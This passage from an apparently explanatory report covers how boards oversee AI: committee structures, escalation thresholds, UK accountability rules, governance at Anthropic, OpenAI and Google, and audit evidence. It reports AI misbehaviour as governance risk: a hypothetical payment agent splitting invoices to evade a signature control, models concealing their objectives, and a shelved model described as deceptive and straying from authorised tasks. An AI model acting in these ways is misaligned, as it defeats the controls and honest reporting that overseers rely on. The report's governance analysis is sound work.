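More large companies now tell investors that their boards oversee AI. *AI's Risk-Reward Reckoning Hits the Boardroom*, by the executive recruiting and advisory firm Korn Ferry, reports that 48% of Fortune 100 companies identify AI as part of the board's oversight of risk, triple the share a year earlier, and that the share assigning AI oversight to a particular committee rose from 11% in 2024 to 40%. Another survey from 2026 found that 45% of directors sat on boards whose audit committees had rewritten their charters to cover AI.

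Lenin Lopez, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher in August 2026, cites a review of the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. Just over half disclosed that their boards oversee AI. Most of those assigned oversight to a committee, usually audit or technology, and the rest kept it with the full board. Fewer disclosed both this oversight and a formal AI policy.

These figures count what companies disclose, and adding a sentence to a shareholder report takes much less effort than overseeing AI. Some boards may have changed little beyond adding that sentence, and others probably discussed AI for years without disclosing it.

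| Who oversees AI | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | It can weigh risk against strategy | It has little time for detail |
| Audit committee | It already oversees controls and hears from internal audit | It is often overloaded, and may focus on the accounts |
| Risk committee | It can compare AI with the company's other large risks | Many companies outside finance don't have one |
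| Technology committee | Its members are more likely to understand the systems | It may also be promoting the company's AI products |

Some boards combine these arrangements. The manufacturer should probably have the full board set the risk appetite and the audit committee oversee the agent, because the main danger is that the agent makes wrong payments, and the internal auditors already report to that committee. A company that sells AI software has more reason to use a technology committee, though it should still send internal audit's findings to the audit committee.

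The choice of committee probably matters less than whether information reaches it. Lopez suggests that directors check whether they can explain where oversight sits, how information gets to them, which manager is responsible for AI governance and how risks are escalated. If directors can't explain how risks are escalated, they may first learn of a failure from the press.

### When managers must tell the board

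Brown (2026) warns in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* that boards often expect an AI incident to resemble a cyberattack. Brown, a security adviser at Microsoft who also sits on company boards, expects people to ask why the company allowed the system to act as it did. He recommends written thresholds for escalation so that staff don't overlook ambiguous failures.

Dollar thresholds are easy to apply, but they should refer to the possible loss rather than the confirmed one. When the manufacturer finds a $2 million payment to a fake supplier, it doesn't yet know whether that was the first such payment or the thirteenth. Until someone checks, staff should assume the fraud began the day the supplier joined the approved list.

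Some serious failures cost nothing at first. Suppose a payment above $50,000 needs a manager's signature, and the agent splits a $60,000 invoice into two payments to avoid the delay. The supplier receives the right amount on time. This is a worse sign than an accidental double payment, because the agent has found a way around a control and could do the same with a forged invoice. The manufacturer therefore needs thresholds for behaviour too:

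| What staff have found | Who must hear | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment to the wrong account | Head of accounts payable | Same day |
| A possible loss above $100,000, or an agent that got around a control | CFO and security chief | Within an hour |
| A possible loss above $1 million, or behaviour that nobody can explain after a day | Chair of the audit committee | Same day |
| A possible loss above $10 million, or a risk of falling below $15 million in cash | Full board | Same day |

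The upper figures are based on the board's risk appetite and the cash the company needs for a normal month. If the thresholds were much lower, directors would hear about routine errors every week and might stop reading the reports.

### Rehearsing an incident

In a tabletop exercise, managers and directors talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do. Brown recommends using one to test what triggers escalation, how the committee makes decisions, and whether the company has the documents it would need.

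The manufacturer's exercise could start with a clerk noticing on a Friday afternoon that nobody in purchasing has heard of a supplier. The CFO is on a flight, and the vendor's support desk reports that the agent is working normally. The participants have to find out who can stop the agent, whether stopping it also stops payments already waiting at the bank, and how to pay the suppliers the factory can't do without. Someone also has to call the bank and the insurer before the weekend.

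Staff should test the stop itself, not just discuss it, by cutting off the agent's access on a quiet day and timing how long payments continue. They might discover that the clerk's "stop" button pauses new invoices but releases everything the agent has already matched.

The evidence for rehearsals comes mostly from cybersecurity. According to Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes good practice examples from Cyber Coordination Group*, a group convened by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that senior managers' sustained involvement in exercises materially improves decisions and communication in live incidents. Such involvement should also help in an AI incident, but an exercise about a hacking attack won't prepare anyone for an AI agent that misbehaves with valid permissions.

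### The chief financial officer's competing duties

The CFO has to make sure the company can survive a loss. The manufacturer's CFO could arrange a $20 million credit line, which would cost $100,000 a year if the bank charged 0.5% a year to keep it open. The line would have covered the cash shortage on the day the company discovered the $26 million fraud. The CFO should check that the bank couldn't withdraw the line after a large loss, when the company would need it.

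The CFO usually arranges the insurance too. Lopez advises companies to involve their insurance advisers before an incident becomes a lawsuit, partly because policies set deadlines for notifying the insurer. The incident plan should include those deadlines.

Lopez recommends that finance, legal, investor relations and technical staff review the company's public statements about AI, and that the company keep documents to support them. For example, if the CFO tells investors that an AI agent has halved the cost of processing invoices, the company should be able to produce the calculation.

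The CFO's strongest influence over AI is often the power to refuse funding, but the CFO is also under pressure to show that AI is profitable. Vinay Menon, a partner at Korn Ferry, says board discussions at many companies outside technology have shifted to when AI will increase profits. Korn Ferry also cites a survey in which institutional investors with $55 trillion in assets asked for more insight into AI's risks and returns.

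A CFO can understate the risk of an AI project by leaving costs out of the expected return. Suppose the manufacturer's agent saves $900,000 a year in wages and the software costs $300,000, so the project appears to gain $600,000. If the controls cost $200,000 and the agent makes $500,000 more in payment errors than the clerks did, the company actually loses $100,000 a year, even before it allows for a rare disaster. A CFO who leaves out those two costs can also easily argue that the controls are too expensive.

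Unpredictable bills make this harder. Deloitte notes that many AI providers now charge by use, so the cost varies from month to month. A sudden rise in the agent's bill may also be an early sign that the agent is stuck in a loop or that someone is misusing it.

Menon adds that "the shelf life of an AI decision is only a few months." The CFO could therefore approve spending on the agent for six months at a time, and release more money only after accounts payable reports the agent's errors and test results.

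At the manufacturer, the CFO estimates the agent's risk, gets the credit for its savings and runs the department that uses it. As an officer, the CFO has a legal duty to report serious problems to the board, but would find it awkward to report that their own project is failing. The risk manager should therefore be able to take a disagreement about the agent directly to the audit committee.

### Named managers in British finance

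British financial regulation goes further than the three lines model by assigning responsibilities to named people. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank, insurer or similar firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

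No senior manager role specifically covers AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects that at many firms attention will fall on the head of operations, who is normally in charge of technology, but notes that many people may be involved in approving and monitoring an AI tool. If a bank's lending model starts rejecting good customers after a vendor's update, the heads of operations, lending and risk might each argue that they took reasonable steps in their own area.

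The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, summarise the result, which the FCA published on July 6. The Mills Review describes five levels of autonomy, named after the part that people play:

- **Operator:** a person asks the AI for help.
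- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI plan and work together.
- **Consultant:** the AI leads, with guidance from the person.
- **Approver:** the AI prepares the work and the person signs off the key steps.
- **Observer:** the AI carries out approved actions while the person monitors it.

Mills concluded that the regime works well at the first three levels. At the last two, it may become hard to identify the manager who is really responsible, or to show that anyone had meaningful control. The review suggests clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, and better tools for testing AI before and after deployment. It does not recommend a new senior manager role. The FCA's board decides which recommendations to adopt.

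No respondent to the review argued for changing the accountability model. Three years earlier, the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reported a similar view among firms, that existing governance structures were sufficient for AI. This agreement is limited evidence that the model works, because few firms would volunteer for another role that exposes an executive to personal penalties.

The FCA has since published guidance twice. On October 19 it published examples of good and poor practice in governance, operational resilience and the treatment of customers, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The second guidance, published in late November, covers AI agents. Business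 Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulated firm and its senior management remain accountable even when another company supplies the technology.

Kirk and colleagues doubt that a firm can satisfy the regime just by saying that a person is "in the loop". They advise firms to document what that person should do, when they can intervene and how they escalate a problem.

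The UK government and the regulators aim to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

The regime doesn't apply to the manufacturer, which isn't a financial firm. But the manufacturer's agent pays most invoices while people only monitor it. This puts the agent at the observer level, where Mills expects responsibility to be hardest to trace. The board could borrow the regime's written statement of responsibilities with almost no effort. A one-page statement could name the head of accounts payable as the owner of the agent's payments and list what that person must check each week.

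### Whether three lines leave nobody in charge

Critics of the three lines model argue that it spreads responsibility too widely. Schuett quotes one complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A clerk may check less carefully because the risk manager will check later, and the risk manager may do the same because internal audit comes next.

Three lines of defense can protect a company no better than one if they depend on the same information, as they often do. Suppose each line's check catches 90% of bad payments. If the checks are independent, only one bad payment in a thousand gets past all three. But if the second and third lines only read the first line's report, they miss whatever it missed, and one in ten gets through.

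Schuett also lists the criticism that managers in the first line often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Another is that the second line may lack the expertise to challenge these managers, and may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. He found no good studies of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. However, the study was small and measured only perceptions.

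Giving one executive the whole job has a worse flaw, because that person would judge their own work. It is better to keep the separate checks but give each decision one owner. The risk manager who fails to challenge a bad threshold is responsible for that failure, while the head of accounts payable remains responsible for the payments. Schuett similarly warns that splitting the top responsibility between executives can dilute it, and that creating a separate AI risk team may do the same.

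The second and third lines also need their own access to the facts. At the manufacturer, the risk manager could get the bank statement directly from the bank, and the auditors could choose which invoices to examine without asking accounts payable.

In an afternoon, a director can separately ask the CFO, the security chief and the head of accounts payable who is responsible for an AI agent's losses and who may restart it after a failure. If their answers differ, the company should settle both questions before it adds another layer of review.

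## How boards oversee the companies that build the most capable models

The directors of a company that builds AI models have to guard against losses to the company and also against mass harm to people who never bought its product. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give different people the power to prevent such harm, and outsiders have seen little of how those people use it.

### Why a developer's board has a harder job

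A developer sells the model itself, so it can't remove the hazard from its business as easily as the manufacturer, which could switch off its payment agent and go back to using clerks. If the developer holds back a new model for a month, it loses a month of sales from that model and may lose some customers to rivals.

The developer's shareholders would also bear only part of the losses from a large disaster, because limited liability caps what they can lose. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, which partly addresses this problem. Directors of this type of Delaware company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's directors can therefore pay for a safeguard that costs shareholders more than it saves them, if it protects enough other people.

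Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so the public can't force them to do so. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

AI developers have had few accidents to learn from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with older high-risk industries, which gradually became safer after accidents. Some harm from AI could be irreversible, and a model might hide dangerous abilities during tests. Boeing's board set up its safety committee only after two crashes, but an AI developer's board may not be able to wait for accidents before it acts.

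### What Anthropic tells investors about catastrophe

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading on November 19. A prospectus lists the risks to the business, partly so that investors can't later complain that the company hid them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

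Anthropic warns in those pages that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company is especially concerned about misuse, weapons and systems that act with high autonomy. It adds that a very large AI accident could cost more than any one insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Two of the warnings affect what a board can know. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including on safety, so a model that pursued aims its developer didn't intend could undermine the work meant to detect those aims. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic expects its ability to measure such problems may decline. Directors might then receive less reliable reports as the models become more dangerous.

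Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the warnings in Anthropic's S-1 filing are too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with its models' aims as ordinary ones. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors.

Even mild warnings to investors could matter in a Delaware court. Anthropic has told investors that its product might endanger humanity, so it could hardly argue that product safety is not a central risk for its board to monitor.

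### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has five kinds of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the voting rights attached to each.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
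| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in the company. Its four members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic described the trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission.

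The trust can elect four of the seven directors, although one of those seats requires additional approval. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise, but they influence the company mainly by choosing directors.

The founders choose the other three directors. Their single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. If most founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The trust's share has no expiry date. The Class F share, however, disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

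Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders own only about a tenth of the company. This arrangement lets them spend more on safety without fear of removal by investors who want faster profits, but it protects them equally from investors who want more caution.

The founders also have money at stake. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, each founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave about $4 billion.

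Until recently, outsiders couldn't read the rules of Anthropic's trust. Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal described them as undisclosed in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later.

Few shareholders will be able to enforce that agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside investors must hold 10% of the relevant voting shares for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit. That stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but a worried investor would want to challenge the conduct of those same parties.

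### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff think a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the safeguards are good enough. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on the risk assessment and the release plan.

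Sharma describes one exception. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's executives rely heavily on the argument that the company's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' AI poses anyway. This check is sensible because any developer could use the same argument to excuse a dangerous release.

In other cases the board could still intervene, since directors can instruct or replace the chief executive. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee its models' security and safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both.

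It is less clear that the board must approve a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such decisions.

If the directors did nothing, the trust could replace the ones it elects, and the new majority could stop the release. But finding suitable directors might take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. So the trust's power is better suited to long disagreements about the company's direction than to urgent ones about a single model.

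The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant on October 7. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, even one about the chief executive's own decision.

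A large majority of shareholders can override the trust. Its designers planned for the required majority to grow as the technology became more powerful (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). A law paper described in Fortune (June 2026) drew attention to the investors' power to end the trust. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. The employees' vote could then decide a dispute over safety, although many of them presumably own shares and would gain from a successful release.

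Frazier also pointed out that the founders helped select the first trustees, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees now choose their own successors, which protects them from later pressure but makes it hard for outsiders to correct a bad choice.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has given a safety committee explicit power to stop releases. In October 2025 it converted its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.

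The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation. Under an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore object that a rule was too weak, without having to prove that managers broke it.

Managers normally decide first whether a model is safe enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's dangers and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then makes the decision, which the board can reverse or replace with a different course.

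This power works only if the committee hears about a problem in time and is willing to act. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaying a model could also reduce the value of the foundation's own stake.

OpenAI has taken some steps to keep the roles separate. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

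OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely too heavily on formal powers. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Still, a committee that halted an important release could face similar pressure from employees and investors.

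If the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, one person Fortune interviewed would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Google's more ordinary structure

Google has no equivalent of the trust or the foundation's committee. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes.

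Under a 2025 version of the safety framework published by Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous ability. These bodies are part of management, so Alphabet's directors can overrule them but depend on management to tell them about decisions that may need overruling.

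| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether a model is safe enough | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | Management, with internal councils |
| Who can stop them | The board | The Safety and Security Committee | Alphabet's board |
| Who has most say over who sits there | The trust | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Page and Brin, through their votes |

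Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it can more easily afford to hold back a model than a company that depends on revenue from its models. It could also survive a disaster that killed many people, so its board especially needs a limit on harm to outsiders that is separate from any limit on the company's own losses.

### How twelve safety frameworks scored

A board can hold managers to a safety framework only if the framework makes definite commitments. Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each framework and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the relevant text and suggested an improvement.

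Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
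| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance. That should be the easiest part to fix, because companies have known for decades how to set up a risk committee, while there is still no known way to measure some dangers of AI. Only three of the twelve developers included a board-level risk committee in their frameworks, and the other nine scored 10% or below on that criterion. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven developers scored zero for involving internal audit.

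All twelve developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The manufacturer's board, by contrast, set its limit as a probability and a dollar amount.

California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but vague wording weakens this requirement, because a company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer a framework that commits the company to less.

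The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires. Many of the judgments were subjective. Two members of the scoring team, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, had also helped write the risk management framework the companies were scored against, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with their approach. But the absence of an audit function is a fairly plain fact regardless of who does the scoring.

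The scores date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since changed its framework. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and its current version includes the rule on approval by the board and the trust. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that some developers were weakening commitments without clear justification, and that standards could fall across the industry if developers judge their risks against their competitors'.

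### What Brussels and Washington now ask

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. One of its commitments is to define who is responsible for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, at every level of the company. The code separates four jobs:

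- **Oversight** belongs to the board or one of its committees.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who manage the risks from the model.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run the core business.
- **Assurance** belongs to internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate.

These jobs make up the three lines model, with the board on top. Judging by the 2025 scores, most developers had neglected the last two. The commitment also covers money, staff and computing power for risk work, and protection for employees who raise concerns. A company could satisfy the commitment on paper by giving somebody a title, so directors should check whether the person who monitors the risk can delay a release.

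Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

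That order is awkward because auditors need criteria to judge a company against. For at least the first month, they may have to use the company's own criteria. Their usefulness will also depend on how much outsiders can establish about a model. If they report to the chief executive, they could find a serious problem that the directors never hear about, so the boards of all six companies should ask to receive the reports directly.

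### Two delays and the boards' part in them

A recent decision by OpenAI shows a developer giving up time or money for safety. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

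The second decision came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

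OpenAI's decision was probably harder than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had already paid to build the model and had a release date, and its managers had to act on a disappointing test result. Anthropic postponed work it had not yet begun and could use the computers for something else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

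According to public accounts, managers made both decisions. OpenAI doesn't seem to have disclosed whether its Safety and Security Committee demanded the cancellation, approved it or only heard about it afterwards. The role of Anthropic's board and trust is just as unclear. Managers choosing caution without an order from the board may be a sign of a healthy company. But these cases can't show whether either board would use its powers as intended, to stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

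To prepare for such a dispute, Sharma suggests that boards ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The CFO would work out which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash and executives' pay. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. If those payments were spread evenly over ten years, 90 days would cost about $20 billion. Anthropic could cover that from its cash, and it would still be selling its existing models. Fear of falling behind is probably a stronger reason not to pause than a shortage of money.

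Pay can also discourage executives from pausing. If their bonuses depend on this year's revenue, a delay costs them money. The board can remove that pressure by adjusting the target whenever it approves a delay. Sharma recommends consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard, and a written record of the reasons for any override before the release goes ahead.

### The case against trusting these arrangements

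The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signers argued that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

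The prospectus partly supports the first charge. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A trust that protects the company's mission is little help if the founders believe the mission requires them to keep up with those rivals.

According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They can agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation without agreeing on what its board should do.

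Anthropic mainly answers that it can't slow the industry alone. Mowshowitz reports that in the prospectus the company is willing to admit outside evaluators on its own but wants its other proposals for slowing down to apply to all developers. If one careful company stopped, less careful ones could overtake it and the public might be no safer. That may well be true of a long pause, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a short one, as Anthropic showed twelve days after the statement by delaying its own training run.

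Anthropic also says it doesn't expect people to believe it without evidence. In the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, promises to publish an account of the company's progress every year. Amodei also chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister, and she can sit on the committee that nominates directors because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its independence rules. The report closes with the trust's commentary, and this will therefore be its most useful part if the trustees are willing to use it to disagree.

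Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to judge how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little. Developers could make this easier without revealing anything useful to a rival. For each major model, they could publish when the board's safety committee reviewed the release, whether any member objected, and whether the review changed the decision.

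## What evidence a board can ask for

A board that asks whether an AI agent is safe will mostly receive documents, such as test results, certificates and auditors' reports. Each supports a fairly narrow claim. Many concern the supplier's office procedures or an earlier version of the software, and a director can easily mistake them for evidence about the agent the company uses today.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

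Auditors offer two main levels of assurance. For **reasonable assurance**, they gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and give a positive opinion, for example that the controls worked in all material respects. For **limited assurance**, they gather less evidence, often from interviews and a quick comparison of records, and report only that they noticed nothing to suggest the controls had failed.

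Suppose the manufacturer wants assurance that its payment agent can pay only approved suppliers. For limited assurance, the auditors might ask the head of accounts payable how the list of approved suppliers works, read the procedure and look at a few payments. For reasonable assurance, they would get the list and the payment records directly from the bank, test a larger sample and try to add a supplier without permission.

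Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that reasonable assurance requires a minimum amount of access to information. Auditors who can't see an AI agent's logs can't give reasonable assurance about its decisions.

Even an audit that gives reasonable assurance can be wrong. Auditors look at samples, and employees who collude can forge the records auditors read. The opinion also covers a past period and allows for errors too small to matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that financial auditors still struggle with an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books turned out not to exist, although EY had approved its accounts for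 years.

### The model, the systems around it and the company's decisions

An auditor can examine how the model behaves, whether the surrounding systems limit the damage from its mistakes, or how the company makes decisions about it. Gomez and colleagues compared these three approaches for companies that build AI models. The questions in this table apply their comparison to the manufacturer.

| What the auditor examines | A question for the manufacturer | How fast the evidence goes stale | Cost |
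|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Does the model obey instructions hidden in an invoice? | Fast, because attacks and models change | High: scarce specialists and repeated tests |
| The systems around it | Does the bank block payments above the cap? | At a medium pace | Medium: ordinary IT auditors can do much of it |
| The company's decisions | Did the risk manager agree to the confidence threshold? | Slowly | Low: mostly interviews and documents |

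The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, the results of a yearly test of a model's behaviour could be three releases out of date by the next test. A company's rules about who may approve a payment, by contrast, might not change for years.

Evidence about decisions is the easiest to obtain and the most durable, but it is also the least direct. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it failed to fix a known software flaw, and attackers used the flaw to steal customers' data. A board that sees only evidence about decisions might learn that the right committee met but not whether the committee's instructions had any effect.

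When a company uses another company's model, the best place to start is usually the systems around the model. For example, a manufacturer whose AI agent pays suppliers can't inspect the model, but it can test the payment cap, the supplier list and the agent's logins. If these controls work, the board needs to know less about the model.

### Documents that a supplier can send

A **system card** is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, safeguards and test results. It is evidence that the developer ran particular tests on a particular version of the model and got those results. The manufacturer should check how often the model obeyed instructions hidden in documents, because the manufacturer's agent reads invoices from strangers.

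But the developer chose the tests and ran them with its own settings, not on the vendor's payment product. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often leave out methods and sometimes don't name the outside testers, so a reader can't judge how hard anyone tried to make the model fail. The vendor may also use an older or cheaper model than the one the card describes.

A **SOC 2 report** contains an accounting firm's opinion on a vendor's controls, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and can give reasonable assurance that, for example, the vendor cancels the logins of employees who leave.

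Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add other subjects. The most relevant of these for a payment product is "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but many reports omit it. The manufacturer's staff should also read the list of controls that customers must run themselves and the list of subcontractors that the auditors excluded. If the model's developer is on the second list, the report does not cover the model.

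**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate is evidence that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, monitors its AI and corrects problems. It typically lasts three years, with yearly checks. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor could hold the certificate and still sell an agent that pays 1% of invoices twice. The certificate may also cover only some of the vendor's products, so the manufacturer should check which ones it covers.

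**AIUC-1** is a standard for AI agents from AIUC, an insurer that requires certification before it sells coverage. It combines a review of the vendor's controls with technical tests of the agent, so it addresses the board's question more directly than the other two. As an insurer, AIUC has a reason to want demanding tests, but it also gains from certifying more customers. A certificate is evidence that the agent withstood certain attacks in one configuration, but the manufacturer may have given its own agent different permissions. Because the standard is so new, there is probably little evidence yet on whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

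Gomez and colleagues accept that certificates make particular technical claims more credible, but they found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers covered company-wide governance or whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

### What the manufacturer can find out for itself

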